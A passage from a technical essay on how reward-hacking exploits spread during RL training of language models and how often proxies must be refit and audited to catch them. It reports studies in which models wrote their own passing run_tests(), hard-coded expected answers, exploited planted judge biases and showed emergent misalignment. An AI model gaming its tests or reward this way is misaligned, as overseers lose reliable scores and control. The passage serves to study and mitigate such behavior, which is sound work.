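(1/a) · [1/q₀ − 2 + ln((1 − q₀)/q₀)].

With q₀ = 0.001 and *a* = 1, this is about 1,005 steps. The share is still only 1% at step 902. It reaches 10% at about step 995 and 90% just 13 steps later.

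These values of *s* and *a* are illustrations, not measurements. With the same values, the starting share has very different effects on the wait:

| Starting share | Steps to one half, leakage only (s = 0.1) | Steps to one half, hack bias only (a = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 46 | 103 |
| 0.1% | 69 | 1,005 |
| 0.01% | 92 | 10,007 |

With leakage, an exploit that starts ten times rarer arrives only 23 steps later. With hack bias alone, the wait is roughly inversely proportional to the starting share, a pattern that experiments on exposure to exploits can test. In both cases, the transition width doesn't depend on the starting share.

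Growth is only approximately logistic, because leakage requires a difference between *h* and *c*, and that difference also produces some hack bias. With positive leakage, growth starts out nearly logistic and speeds up once *q* is comparable to s/a.

The hack-bias curve is the smooth solution of a simple equation, but on most plots it would look like a sudden break, with little visible change for a thousand steps and then a complete takeover by the exploit in about a dozen. A long flat period followed by a steep rise is therefore not evidence of a true discontinuity.

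### The largest shift between refits

In logistic growth, the share changes most during an interval centered on the step where *q* is one half. To see why, slide an interval of fixed length *T* along the curve. The change across it is largest when the slopes at its two ends are equal, since otherwise a small slide toward the steeper end would increase the change. The slope is s · q(1 − q), so equal slopes mean that the two shares add up to 1. The log-odds at the ends are then −sT/2 and +sT/2, and the change in share is

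tanh(sT/4).

For *s* = 0.1, this gives:

| Refit interval T | Largest change in exploit share |
|---|---|
| 100 steps | 0.99 |
| 10 steps | 0.24 |
| 1 step | 0.025 |

For hack bias alone, the slope a · q²(1 − q) reaches its maximum of 4a/27 at *q* = 2/3, so the share changes by at most 4aT/27 in an interval of *T* steps. With *a* = 1, this bound is about 0.15 for one step. For ten steps it is above 1, which is uninformative because a share cannot change by more than 1, but solving the equation gives a maximum change of about 0.80.

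In terms of the transition width *W*, the largest change is at most about 1.1 · T/W for logistic growth and 2 · T/W for hack bias alone. Keeping it below 10 percentage points therefore requires about 11 refits per transition width for logistic growth and 20 for hack bias alone.

A short enough refit interval can resolve any continuous rise in the exploit share, however steep, but not a policy's jump to a new optimum. The interval can't be shorter than one training step, so if the exploit share moves 15 points in a single step, only smaller steps can reduce the shift further.

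If the outputs within each group stay the same, the change in share is a reasonable measure of the per-interval shift and equals the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to any event. The earth mover's distance is then the change in share multiplied by the average distance between the exploit outputs and the outputs they replace. Ordinary learning also changes the policy's outputs, so the full shift can be larger.

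### When exploits take over in coding runs

*SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) recorded 325 GRPO runs that trained Qwen3 models with 0.6 billion and 4 billion parameters on LeetCode programming problems. In 305 runs, the prompt named run_tests() as the function that would evaluate the solution, but didn't include its code. The model could write its own run_tests() and earn full reward by passing it. In the other 20, the model could earn full reward by hard-coding the answers to the examples in the prompt.

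Deng and colleagues define onset as the first step at which at least half of the sampled answers are exploits. In the runs with run_tests(), they also count a correct solution as an exploit if it comes with a rigged test, so an exploit share of one half doesn't mean that half of the solutions are wrong.

An exploit's starting share did not determine its onset. In one comparison, the policy that exploited more before training took longer to reach an exploit share of one half. In the runs with visible examples, ordinary wrong solutions that happened to pass the examples were fairly common at first and clear hard-coding was much rarer, but hard-coding eventually dominated. Both findings fit the growth equation, in which an exploit with a higher growth rate can overtake one that starts with a larger share.

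#### Number of answers per prompt

Sampling more answers per prompt led to earlier onset. Deng and colleagues suggest that a larger sample is more likely to include a rare exploit, which training can then reinforce. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026) gives a related result for correct answers under GRPO. An answer with probability *P* takes on the order of 1/(KP) steps to appear among *K* samples, and until then it loses probability to the answers that do appear. GRPO responds only to rewards, so the same reasoning applies to a rare exploit that passes the checker.

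Suppose each answer to a problem has a 0.1% chance of using an exploit, and all other answers fail. A group of 16 answers includes the exploit 1.6% of the time, and a group of 64 includes it 6.2% of the time. With a plain average over the group, the larger group wouldn't change the expected push toward the exploit, because each answer would count for only a quarter as much. But GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which gives a lone success a larger bonus in a larger group. As a result, four times as many answers roughly double the expected push.

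The exploit is also unlikely to spread separately on each problem, because each problem is sampled so few times. At the default setting of 16 problems per step, one pass through the 992 problems in the main set takes 62 steps. Runs on that set lasted 222 steps on average, so a typical problem came up only three or four times. If the exploit has a 0.1% probability on a problem, it would take about 63 visits to appear there once. For a rare exploit to take over in a run of this length, learning it on some problems must make it more likely on others.

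#### Learning rate and problem order

The learning rate also mattered. Deng and colleagues used 7 × 10⁻⁵ by default, but 3 × 10⁻⁵ in one of the recipes they tested with ten runs. For that recipe, their simulator and a sample of real runs both predicted the onset with zero error. They assign the final step as the onset when a run never reaches one half, so the exploit probably rarely or never took over in those runs. However, a lower learning rate slows all learning, so a late onset doesn't by itself mean that the policy learned more of the task first.

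Presenting the problems from easiest to hardest led to an earlier onset than many other orders did. Deng and colleagues suggest that this order leaves the hardest problems for late in training, when correct answers are too rare to compete with the exploit.

They also used their simulator to choose four problem orders designed to delay the exploit. In real training, onset came 96.6% later on average with these orders than with four baseline orders. Accuracy before onset, counting only correct answers without exploits, was 4.7% higher in relative terms. At a fixed refit interval, a later onset allows more refits before the exploit takes over, but it doesn't necessarily make the takeover slower.

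#### Differences between repeated runs

Even runs with the same settings had different onsets. Deng and colleagues ran each of eight recipes ten times with the larger model. They repeatedly split each recipe's ten runs into two groups of five and used one group's median onset to predict the other's. The error averaged 23.5% and ranged from zero for the recipe with the low learning rate to 44.5% for the one that put the problems with the most initial exploits last.

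The SimHack simulator had an average error of 11.3%, although it was fitted to only ten runs of the smaller model. Without the low-learning-rate recipe, the errors are about 27% for the real runs and 13% for the simulator. The simulator has an advantage because its median comes from 100 simulated runs instead of five real ones.

For each problem, SimHack tracks how far training has moved the log-odds of a correct answer and of an exploit. Without a smoothing term, the update is

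Δₜ₊₁ = (1 + ηA)Δₜ + ηb,

where Δ is the movement so far, η reflects the learning rate, and *A* and *b* depend on the answers sampled at that step, including answers to other problems. If *A* is zero and *b* is constant, the log-odds rise at a steady rate, which is logistic growth. If *b* increases with the number of exploits in the sample, growth accelerates, as it does under hack bias. The simulator can therefore fit either pattern, and its accuracy doesn't favor one over the other.

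The variation between runs makes it risky to schedule a refit from a single pilot run. If onset in the pilot occurs at step 200, a 23.5% error is 47 steps, which could be longer than the whole transition. Deng and colleagues report no transition widths for these runs, so their data are more informative about when an exploit takes over than about how quickly.

### Onset and speed with planted biases

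Wang and colleagues, who planted biases in a judge model, provide some information about both. They trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on VerInstruct for following instructions and HealthBench for medical questions. A larger model scored each answer against a rubric, and a second judge added a bonus of 0.5 if the answer showed the planted bias. The exploit therefore earned extra reward, whereas in Moya and colleagues' equation exploits and correct answers earn the same.

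The four biases favored particular words, a warm or polite tone, self-praise, and a fixed three-part format. Six of the eight combinations of bias and dataset produced an exploit. The other two, tone on VerInstruct and format on HealthBench, did not within the standard training period. Wang and colleagues suggest that these behaviors were too rare in those tasks for the policy to discover them.

To date each onset, they tried 12 pairs of thresholds and took the most common result. Each pair set a minimum score gap and a minimum share of high-scoring answers that used the exploit, with the required share between 15% and 30%. The range of onsets across the 12 pairs gives a rough idea of how sharp the early rise was.

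| Dataset and bias | Onset (step) | Range across thresholds | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench, tone | 68 | 68–79 | 1.02 |
| HealthBench, words | 91 | 91–95 | 0.91 |
| VerInstruct, words | 116 | 115–161 | 1.09 |
| VerInstruct, format | 301 | 301–443 | 0.86 |
| HealthBench, self-praise | 460 | 460–466 | 0.57 |
| VerInstruct, self-praise | 478 | 478–492 | 0.53 |

The last column compares the odds of the biased behavior in successful and unsuccessful answers during the first 60 steps. A ratio above 1 means the behavior was more common in successful answers. The lowest ratios went with the latest onsets, although the two rankings don't match exactly.

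In Wang and colleagues' explanation, which resembles leakage, training on the task reinforces a behavior that often appears in good answers and discourages one that mostly appears in bad answers. However, the odds ratio measures how often the behavior and good answers occur together, not whether the gradients for the behavior and the task align. Six runs is also a small sample.

When an exploit appeared was largely unrelated to how fast it spread. Self-praise on HealthBench did not appear until step 460, but it then crossed the strictest pair of thresholds within six steps of crossing the loosest pair. Once a late exploit begins to spread, it can therefore leave as little time for correction as an early one.

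#### Estimating the transition width

Wang and colleagues don't report transition widths, but for two exploits they list the steps at which the share of high-scoring answers first reached certain levels. They repeated these runs with three sizes of bonus. For the favored words on HealthBench, the steps were:

| Bonus | 20% | 40% | 60% | Estimated transition width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 139 | 151 | 168 | 71 steps |
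| 0.5 | 93 | 103 | 111 | 44 steps |
| 1.0 | 80 | 91 | 100 | 49 steps |

The last column is an estimate that assumes logistic growth from 10% to 90%. With a bonus of 0.5, the log-odds rose by about 0.10 per step, the same speed as in the logistic illustration.

These figures also allow a rough test of the two growth curves. Logistic growth predicts that going from 40% to 60% takes 0.83 times as long as going from 20% to 40%, while hack bias alone predicts 0.47 times as long. The observed ratio was about 0.8 with bonuses of 0.5 and 1.0, close to logistic growth. With a bonus of 0.3, the ratio was 1.4, so the rise slowed, which neither curve predicts. Three crossings per run are weak evidence, since random variation could shift any of them by a few steps. The crossings also start at 20%, so they can't rule out a different pattern while the exploit was rare.

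The format bias on VerInstruct spread much more slowly. With a bonus of 0.5, it reached 20% at step 171, 25% at step 224 and 30% at step 311. At that average pace, its transition would take more than 1,100 steps, and the spread was already slowing down. This was probably because the format was hard to produce. When Wang and colleagues asked the untrained model for each behavior, it produced the format 66% of the time and the others 95% to 100% of the time.

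Wang and colleagues conclude that the size of the bonus hardly affects how fast an exploit spreads. The format bias did take about the same time to rise from 20% to 30% with every bonus. Their results for the favored words fit this conclusion less well, since these took 29 steps to go from 20% to 60% with the smallest bonus and 18 to 20 steps with the others.

Under logistic growth, keeping the shift below 10 percentage points would require a refit about every 4 steps for the favored words, but only about every 100 steps for the format. These figures are based on shares of high-scoring answers, which probably overstate the shares among all answers because the bonus helps biased answers score highly. The 6,000-step intervals in Wolf and colleagues' experiments are so much longer that they might still be too long for the favored words, even if step sizes differ greatly.

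### Exploits that stall, disappear or never start

Some exploits start to spread but don't take over completely. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) extended coding runs on an easier dataset from 400 steps to 800. Exploit rates and performance barely changed, and the differences were not statistically significant, so the exploit had leveled off rather than continuing to spread slowly.

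The factor p(1 − p) may explain why the exploit share can stay low and stable on easy problems. The policy may soon pass nearly every test on these problems, many of them honestly. Nearly all answers then earn the same reward, which leaves little pressure to change the mix of honest and exploiting answers. A team that sees a low, stable exploit share therefore has reason to be careful about moving to harder problems, where the pressure could return.

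Exploits can also disappear without any refit. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, trained four open models on programming problems with three deliberate loopholes. When the prompt described the loopholes but told the models not to use them, all four learned to exploit them at most settings of the KL penalty. In one run, a 32-billion-parameter Olmo model learned the exploit and later stopped using it. A drop in the exploit share after a refit can therefore be attributed to the refit only if the share stays high in a comparison run without one.

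In a second experiment, Golechha and colleagues removed the descriptions from the prompts and instead trained the models beforehand on about 70,000 synthetic documents describing the exploits. Both Olmo models learned to exploit the loopholes in each of two runs, while both GPT-OSS models failed to. When the prompts also described the loopholes, all four models learned to exploit them. So training on descriptions of an exploit was not always enough to make it spread, and changing the prompt could start the spread without any change to the loopholes.

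Golechha and colleagues reproduced a 2025 experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, in which models that learned to exploit coding tasks also became misaligned on unrelated tests. They found this effect less consistently. It was clear for the larger Olmo model after training on the documents, compared with the same training without loopholes. The smaller Olmo model's overall increase in misalignment was less certain because its comparison model had also drifted toward misalignment, although one run behaved badly 65% of the time in a test called Frame Colleague.

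Golechha and colleagues tested most models at only a single point, just after exploit use peaked, so their results don't show in general whether other misbehavior begins with the exploit or only after the exploit has become common. This timing affects how much harm a late refit could allow. If the misbehavior begins while the exploit is still spreading, missing even one transition could have effects outside the coding task, which labels on coding answers wouldn't reveal.

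## Whether shorter steps restore a bounded shift

A team that sees large shifts between refits can correct the proxy by less at each refit, or optimize the policy for fewer steps before the next one. Only optimizing for fewer steps directly limits how far the outputs move.

### Smaller corrections to the proxy

In the padding example, the policy pads its answers when θ, the reward for detail, is above 1/2, and each refit resets θ to the average worth of the latest detail. If a KL penalty spreads the switch to padding over a range of width *w*, a full refit sets θ to

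G(θ) = 1 − σ((θ − 1/2)/w),

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) is the logistic function and σ((θ − 1/2)/w) is the share of padded answers. G has slope −1/(4w) at the stable point, θ = 1/2, so full refitting settles there if *w* is above 1/4 and alternates if it is below.

A damped refit moves θ only a fraction η of the way to its new value:

θ ← (1 − η)θ + ηG(θ).

The slope of this update at the stable point is 1 − η(1 + 1/(4w)). It stays above −1, and the loop converges, if

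η < 2 / (1 + 1/(4w)).

For *w* = 0.01, the limit is 0.077. Starting from θ = 0, three choices of η give these results:

| η | Long-run θ | Long-run share of padded answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | alternates between 0 and 1 | alternates between 0% and 100% |
| 0.2 | alternates between 0.445 and 0.555 | alternates between 0.4% and 99.6% |
| 0.05 | settles at 0.5 | settles at 50% |

With η = 0.2, the proxy looks nearly stable while the policy's behavior changes almost completely at every refit. With η = 0.05, the loop converges, but one refit along the way still raises the padding share from 19% to 54%. Keeping every shift below 10 percentage points requires an η of about 0.015. At that value, θ takes about 46 refits to reach 1/2 instead of about 14, and each refit requires new labels.

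If the response is a true jump, no positive η is small enough to restore a bounded shift. Below the threshold, a refit raises θ by η(1 − θ), and above it, a refit lowers θ by ηθ. After reaching the threshold, θ crosses it at every refit but stays within η/2 of it. With η = 0.1, θ ends up alternating between 0.474 and 0.526, and with η = 0.01, between 0.4975 and 0.5025. In both cases, the policy switches between no padding and all padding.

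### Over-correction and self-reinforcement

Damping works in the gradual case because the response is self-correcting. A higher θ produces worse detail, so the next refit lowers θ. The only problem is that a full refit lowers it too far. Damping can't help with a strong self-reinforcing response, in which a higher θ produces data that push θ higher still.

If G has slope *s* at a stable point, the damped update has slope 1 − η(1 − s). When *s* is negative, however steep, a small enough positive η brings the damped slope between −1 and 1. When *s* is above 1, the damped slope stays above 1 for every positive η. The table shows both cases for a squared loss, starting from θ = 0, with η = 0.5 for the half refits.

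| Refit | Outcome 1 − 1.5θ, full refit | Outcome 1 − 1.5θ, half refit | Outcome 1 + 1.5θ, full refit | Outcome 1 + 1.5θ, half refit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | −0.5 | 0.375 | 2.5 | 1.125 |
| 3 | 1.75 | 0.406 | 4.75 | 1.906 |
| 4 | −1.625 | 0.398 | 8.125 | 2.883 |

Both responses have a sensitivity of 1.5, so the contraction theorem applies to neither. With half refits, the self-correcting response converges to 0.4, while the other still diverges, but more slowly.

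*Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (Mendler-Dünner, Perdomo and colleagues, 2020) proves the general version. Its learner takes gradient steps, which for a squared loss are the same as damped refits. With the loss −βzθ + γθ²/2 and an outcome *z* of 1 + εθ, a step of size η multiplies θ by 1 − η(γ − εβ) and then adds ηβ. If ε is above γ/β, the multiplier exceeds 1 at any step size, and θ diverges. The paper also proves that a small enough constant step converges for every response with ε below γ/β, provided the stable point isn't on the boundary of the allowed parameters.

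Damping slows convergence when a self-reinforcing response is already weak enough to converge. If the slope is 0.9, a full refit removes 10% of the remaining distance to the stable point, while a refit with η = 0.1 removes only 1%.

A self-reinforcing loop could arise if judges grade each answer against others they have seen recently, so that padding looks more acceptable as it becomes more common. Suppose θ is now the reward for padding, and each refit moves it toward the current share of padded answers. With *w* = 0.1, the padding share as a function of θ has a slope of 2.5 at θ = 1/2. If θ starts at 0.51 and η is 0.1, the padding share rises from 52% to 96% in 30 refits, but never by more than 2.6 points per refit. If θ starts at 0.49, padding declines just as slowly. A monitor that alerted only to sharp shifts in outputs between refits would miss both changes. Small shifts can therefore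 add up to a large change when the labels drift along with the policy, so some audits need a fixed standard.

### Less optimization between refits

Shortening the refit interval limits the response itself. Suppose that the proxy scores an exploit Δ points above the alternatives, and that the log-odds of the exploit rise by κΔ per training step. If they start an interval at u₀, the exploit share after *T* steps is

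q = σ(u₀ + κTΔ).

The derivative of *q* with respect to Δ is κT · q(1 − q), which is at most κT/4. Halving the interval halves this bound.

Training to completion under a KL penalty of weight τ gives a different bound. At the optimum, the advantage multiplies the exploit's starting odds by e^(Δ/τ), so the derivative is at most 1/(4τ). (The width *w* in the padding example is a penalty weight of this kind.) If the penalty pulls the log-odds back toward their starting value in proportion to how far they have moved, the bound after *T* steps is

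(1 − e^(−κτT)) / (4τ),

which is below both of the others.

One of the planted biases, the preference for particular words on HealthBench, gives a rough value for κ. With a bonus of 0.5, the log-odds rose by about 0.10 per step, so κ was about 0.2. The bounds are then:

| Refit interval | No penalty | Weak penalty (τ = 0.01) | Strong penalty (τ = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 steps | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
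| 20 steps | 1.0 | 0.98 | 0.43 |
| 200 steps | 10 | 8.2 | 0.50 |
| 6,000 steps | 300 | 25 | 0.50 |

A weak penalty makes almost no difference over short intervals and still allows a very steep response over long ones. With a bound of 25, lowering the exploit's advantage by 0.02 could cut its share by almost half. A strong penalty keeps the response gentle at any interval but also slows useful learning.

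The assumption that growth is proportional to the advantage holds only partly. With a bonus of 0.3, the log-odds rose by about 0.06 per step, as expected, but with a bonus of 1.0 they rose by only about 0.09 instead of the predicted 0.20. This is probably because GRPO divides rewards by their standard deviation. If the exploit's advantage were the only difference between the answers in a group, this division would remove the advantage's size and keep only its sign, so an advantage of 0.001 would drive the exploit as fast as an advantage of 1. Reducing the advantage would then not slow the exploit until the advantage changed sign. A shorter interval would still limit the shift, because the log-odds can move only so far in a given number of steps.

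*Performative Prediction in a Stateful World* (Brown, Hod and Kalemaj, 2020) gives a model that lets us compare a slow policy directly with a slow proxy. In each round, the new data are a mixture of a fraction 1 − δ of the old data and a fraction δ of the full response to the latest model. Applied to the padding example with a true jump, full refits and δ = 0.1, this model gives the same equation for θ as damped refits with η = 0.1, so θ again ends up alternating between 0.474 and 0.526. But the padding share moves only between 47.4% and 52.6%, whereas under damped refits it moved between 0% and 100%. Slowing the policy therefore restores a bounded shift even when the response it is moving toward has a jump, though about half of the answers are still padded.

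### Policies that continue from where they stopped

The bound κT/4 applies to a single interval with a fixed starting point. In most refit loops, each round of training continues from the last, so small changes can accumulate.

Suppose the padding policy trains continuously without a KL penalty. Padding has an advantage of θ − 1/2, and *u* is its log-odds. Near an even split, the padding share is about 1/2 + u/4, so a full refit sets the advantage to about −u/4. Training for *T* steps then changes *u* by −κTu/4, so each interval between refits multiplies *u* by 1 − κT/4. The loop settles if κT is below 8, which for κ = 0.2 means intervals shorter than 40 steps.

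Late labels halve this limit. If people label the outputs from before the latest interval, each correction responds to a policy that has since changed. For κT above η, each refit then multiplies the size of a small oscillation by

√(1 + η(κT/4 − 1)).

Oscillations die out only if κT is below 4, whatever the value of η. Above 4, damping slows their growth but can't stop it. For example, with κT = 6 and η = 0.01, θ stays within 0.055 of 1/2 and the padding share changes by at most about 8 percentage points per refit, but these changes add up to a cycle that takes the share from 4% to 96% and back every 63 refits. Halving the interval, which lowers κT to 3, makes the cycle die out.

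Shorter intervals help only if labels arrive quickly enough. If labeling always takes *D* training steps, then by a standard result on delayed feedback, stability requires κD to be below 2π even with continuous refitting. For κ = 0.2, this limits *D* to about 31 steps. A team that waits a week for labels gains little stability by refitting every hour on week-old labels.

Shortening the interval cannot bound the shift when the response is self-reinforcing and the policy keeps its earlier changes. If the judges come to accept padding as it spreads, each interval multiplies *u* by 1 + κT/4, and shorter intervals produce about the same growth per training step. Restarting the policy from the same checkpoint each round would help if κT is below 4, and so would a penalty weight above 1/4.

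Brown and colleagues give a general convergence condition for data that depend on both the latest model and the previous data. They assume that the new distribution moves by at most ε times the change in the model plus ε times the change in the previous distribution. Retraining converges if

ε(1 + β/γ) < 1.

When β equals γ, this requires ε below 1/2, whereas a response without memory needs only ε below 1. Their example shows that the stricter limit is necessary. It uses a squared loss and an outcome of 1 + εd + εθ, where *d* is the previous outcome. Retraining sets θ to *d*, so each round multiplies the change in θ by 2ε. With ε = 0.6, the changes grow by 20% per round.

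A single-round test would miss this problem because it would show the outcome moving by only 0.6 times the change in θ, which looks safe. If θ then stayed fixed, the outcome would keep moving until it had changed by ε/(1 − ε) = 1.5 times as much as θ. To estimate sensitivity in a refit loop, a team would therefore need to keep training against a slightly altered proxy until the outputs stopped changing. The sign also matters, because if the outcome were 1 + εd − εθ, the two effects would cancel after the first refit and retraining would converge almost immediately.

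Brown and colleagues also studied waiting for the population to settle before each refit. In a credit-scoring simulation, three groups of loan applicants responded to the current model, the previous one and the one before that. At the two lower sensitivities they tested, retraining every third round converged after fewer retrainings but more rounds than retraining every round. This could suit proxy correction, where labels are often scarcer than computation.

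### Early and late releases

Updating a proxy and training a policy against the new version are separate decisions. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues compare two schedules for releasing a model. Under greedy deployment, the learner releases the model after each update on a single data point. Under lazy deployment, it makes many updates on data from the same distribution before the next release. Under both, the population responds fully to each release.

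Both schedules converge if ε is below γ/β, but they differ in how many releases they need. To bring the expected squared distance from the stable point down to 0.0001, greedy deployment needs on the order of 10,000 releases. Lazy deployment needs on the order of 100 if the number of updates before each release grows with the square of the release number, although it uses more data in total. (These figures ignore constant factors.)

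In experiments, greedy deployment, which releases every update, did better when the response was weak, while lazy deployment, which collects more labels between releases, did better when it was strong. In a credit-scoring simulation where convergence was guaranteed only for sensitivities below about 0.011, greedy deployment did better at 0.001 and lazy deployment did much better at 100. So when a policy fully re-optimizes against every new proxy, releasing corrections more often can be worse than collecting more labels first. The advantage of a short interval comes from stopping the policy before it can respond fully, so these results don't contradict it.

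The method in *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) reduces the number of releases much further. It finds a stable mixture of models for any response, including one with jumps, by repeatedly halving the space of possible models. For a convex loss with *d* parameters and a permitted error of *e*, the number of releases grows roughly as d · log(1/e).

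With one parameter, the idea is ordinary bisection. In the threshold example, a team would try 1/2 and see an outcome of 1, try 3/4 and see 0, try 5/8 and see 0, and so on. After ten releases it would have 1/2, which induces 1, and 0.501, which induces 0. An even mixture of the two is stable to within about 0.0005. Pooled refitting would take about 7,000 rounds to reach the same error.

Stability doesn't require small steps, since the first few releases in this example are far apart and the outputs flip between them. The count also grows with the number of parameters, so the method would be impractical for a large reward model even if its loss were convex. Farina and Perdomo prove that for high accuracy no method can do much better in the worst case. They also show that if εβ/γ is at most 1, the average of the models in the mixture is also stable. In the threshold example, where ε is infinite,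 the average is close to 1/2 and isn't stable.

Some loops have several learners, such as separate reward models for helpfulness and safety. In *Multi-agent Performative Prediction*, Piliouras and Yu (2022) prove that when several learners predict the same outcome, update rates that are too high can make a stable system unstable and even chaotic. Farina and Perdomo describe an earlier convergence condition, which requires the squares of the learners' εβ/γ ratios to add up to less than 1. Four learners with a ratio of 0.6 each would fail it, although each would converge alone. If every learner uses a no-regret algorithm, such as gradient descent with shrinking steps, Farina and Perdomo's stable-mixture guarantee extends to the whole group.

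### Who adapts to whom

Relative speed can also change which outcome a loop reaches. *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* (Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues, 2021) studies a decision-maker and a population that both learn over time. If one side updates much faster, it can settle on its best response before the slower side moves again. The slower side then does best by choosing its action with that response in mind, which makes it the leader in the game-theoretic sense. For example, if a spam filter retrains every few hours and spammers change their emails once a week, the spammers are the leaders because their success depends on how the filter will react.

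When the decision-maker and the population have directly opposed interests, neither does worse by following than by leading. In some other cases, both gain when the population leads. Zrnic and colleagues analyze a linear regression in which people can shift their features by up to a budget *B* to raise their predicted outcome. If the true coefficients have length 1 and *B* is 2, having the population lead instead of the decision-maker reduces the decision-maker's avoidable loss from 0.40 to 0.25 and raises the population's gain from 0.4 to 0.5. When people lead, they do best to shift their features by only 1, because a larger shift would make the decision-maker give those features less weight.

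This supports frequent refits, but only if the policy receives its rewards from the corrected proxy. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the current proxy scores each answer, so nothing in training discourages an exploit that the next refit will penalize. Even with rewards from the corrected proxy, the policy might learn to provoke favorable corrections. Zrnic and colleagues cite ride-sharing drivers who logged off together to trigger surge pricing, then returned when fares had risen. Their guarantees also assume that one side updates much faster than the other. In their simulations, the faster side made 100 or 200 updates for each update by the slower side.

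### The exact conditions for guaranteed improvement

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's guarantee for interactive correction is about true value rather than stability. In their model of attributes that share limited resources, each interval of length *T* between corrections improves the true value if these conditions hold:

1. True value is a smooth, concave function of the attributes, and resource use is a smooth, convex one. Both increase with every attribute. The feasible states above any given level of value must also form a closed and bounded set.
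2. The person ranks the attributes by how much value each adds per unit of extra resources. The proxy includes the highest-ranked ones, and the last one included must rank strictly above the first one left out.
3. The proxy equals true value with the omitted attributes frozen at their current levels.
4. The optimizer is efficient. It never chooses a state if another feasible state would score at least as well while changing no attribute by more and at least one by less.
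5. The optimizer's speed stays below some limit *v*, and every state within a distance *vT* lies in the region where a higher proxy score means higher true value.

The region in the last condition shrinks as the loop succeeds. Suppose two attributes, *a* and *b*, have a true value of *a* + *b* and a limit of 100 on *a*² + *b*². At *a* = 6 and *b* = 8, the value is 14. An extra unit of *a* uses fewer resources than an extra unit of *b*, so the proxy should count only *a*. Raising *a* at the expense of *b* keeps the value above 14 until *a* reaches 8, so the safe distance is 2. At *a* = 7, the value is 14.14, close to the maximum, and *a* can rise by only 0.14 before the value falls below its current level.

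If each interval raises the attribute in the proxy by 1, the next interval raises *a* to 8 and returns the value to 14. The person then switches the proxy to *b*, and the same thing happens in reverse. The value cycles between 14 and 14.14 forever, with a bounded shift and little harm. In the general proof, the benefit of a trade grows in proportion to the distance moved and to the gap between the attributes' rankings, while the error from curvature grows with the square of the distance. The interval therefore has to shrink as the gap closes.

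This guarantee doesn't cover an optimizer that jumps, since no finite *v* limits its speed. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that the loop reaches the best possible state if the optimizer holds every omitted attribute fixed and each proxy includes the highest- and lowest-ranked attributes. That result needs no speed limit, because the proxy then equals true value in every state the optimizer can reach. Both results require the person to rank every attribute that matters, including any that an exploit is damaging unnoticed.

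## What a refit can learn before an exploit is common

Refitting more often limits how far an exploit can spread before the next correction, but only if the correction addresses the exploit. If none of the labeled outputs used in a refit contains the exploit, the proxy will usually keep scoring it highly, however recent the labels are. A reward model may sometimes generalize from similar failures, but a team can't count on that. So while an exploit is rare, the number of outputs people audit matters as much as how often they refit.

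### How many audits it takes to find an exploit

If the exploit share is *q* and people audit *n* randomly chosen outputs, the chance that none of them uses the exploit is (1 − q)ⁿ, or about e^(−nq) when *q* is small. For a 95% chance of finding at least one case, this must equal 0.05. That gives nq = ln 20, which is almost exactly 3, so

q ≈ 3/n.

With 300 audits, a team can expect to find an exploit once its share reaches about 1%. In the logistic example, where the log-odds rise by *s* = 0.1 per step, that share would reach one half 46 steps later. Ten times as many audits would lower the detectable share to 0.1% and add 23 steps of warning, and another tenfold increase would add 23 more.

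By the same rule, if 300 audits find no cases of the exploit, the team can be 95% confident that its share is below about 1%, but not that the exploit is absent.

One example may not be enough to refit a proxy. A 95% chance of finding at least ten examples requires an expected number of about 15.7, so with 300 audits the exploit's share must be around 5%. From there, the share takes 29 more steps to reach one half.

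Auditors also make mistakes. If they recognize only half of the exploits they see, the smallest detectable share doubles. If they wrongly flag 1% of honest outputs, 300 audits produce about three false alarms, as many as the real ones when 1% of outputs are exploits.

Auditing only high-scoring outputs can make rare exploits easier to find, because exploits score highly by definition. If a checker passes 20% of outputs, 300 audits of passed outputs can find an exploit that appears in 1% of them, or 0.2% of all outputs. Deng and colleagues' simulator ranks training problems by how strongly an exploit on one problem spreads to others, and auditors could use that ranking to decide where to look first.

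These figures apply only if people audit the situations where the exploit occurs. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that its pre-release audits had not warned of misalignment as severe as its models showed in several cybersecurity incidents. It has since added tests aimed at that behavior, including a misconfigured task with no legitimate solution. More audits of ordinary tasks might not have helped.

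### Dividing a fixed labeling budget

Suppose people can label 10 outputs per training step on average, and each refit uses a fresh batch from the current policy. Intervals of 100, 10 and 1 steps then provide 1,000, 100 and 10 labels per refit. By the 3/n rule, these batches detect exploit shares of about 0.3%, 3% and 30%. (The approximation is rough for ten labels, and the exact figure is 26%.)

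The longest interval detects the rarest exploits, but it also gives them the most time to grow. If a refit falls just before the exploit becomes detectable, the next chance to find it comes a full interval later. For *s* = 0.1, the shares are:

| Refit interval | Detectable share, fresh labels | Share one interval later | Detectable share, pooled labels | Share one interval later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
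| 100 steps | 0.3% | 98.5% | 0.3% | 98.5% |
| 10 steps | 3% | 8% | 1.9% | 5% |
| 1 step | 26% | 28% | 2.8% | 3% |

With fresh labels alone, the best interval *T* is 1/s, or 10 steps here. This minimizes the exploit's odds one interval after it becomes detectable, which are roughly (3/10T) · e^(sT). A slower exploit would favor a longer interval, but in practice the team doesn't know *s* for an exploit it hasn't found yet.

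Pooling labels across refits removes most of the penalty for refitting often. Old labels are still correct because the true objective hasn't changed, so a team that refits at every step can combine hundreds of small batches. However, most old batches were collected when the exploit was even rarer. In this example, about 63% of the exploit cases the team can expect to have found come from the last 10 steps, and 86% from the last 20. Pooling therefore can't match the 0.3% achieved by a team that saves 1,000 labels for a single moment, although that team may use them at the wrong moment.

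Pooling also dilutes the evidence of the exploit. By step 1,000, the team has 10,000 labels, and perhaps three of them show the exploit. A refit that weights every label equally may hardly change the proxy's score for the exploit, so the team may need to give extra weight to recent labels or to known exploits.

### The delay before a correction takes effect

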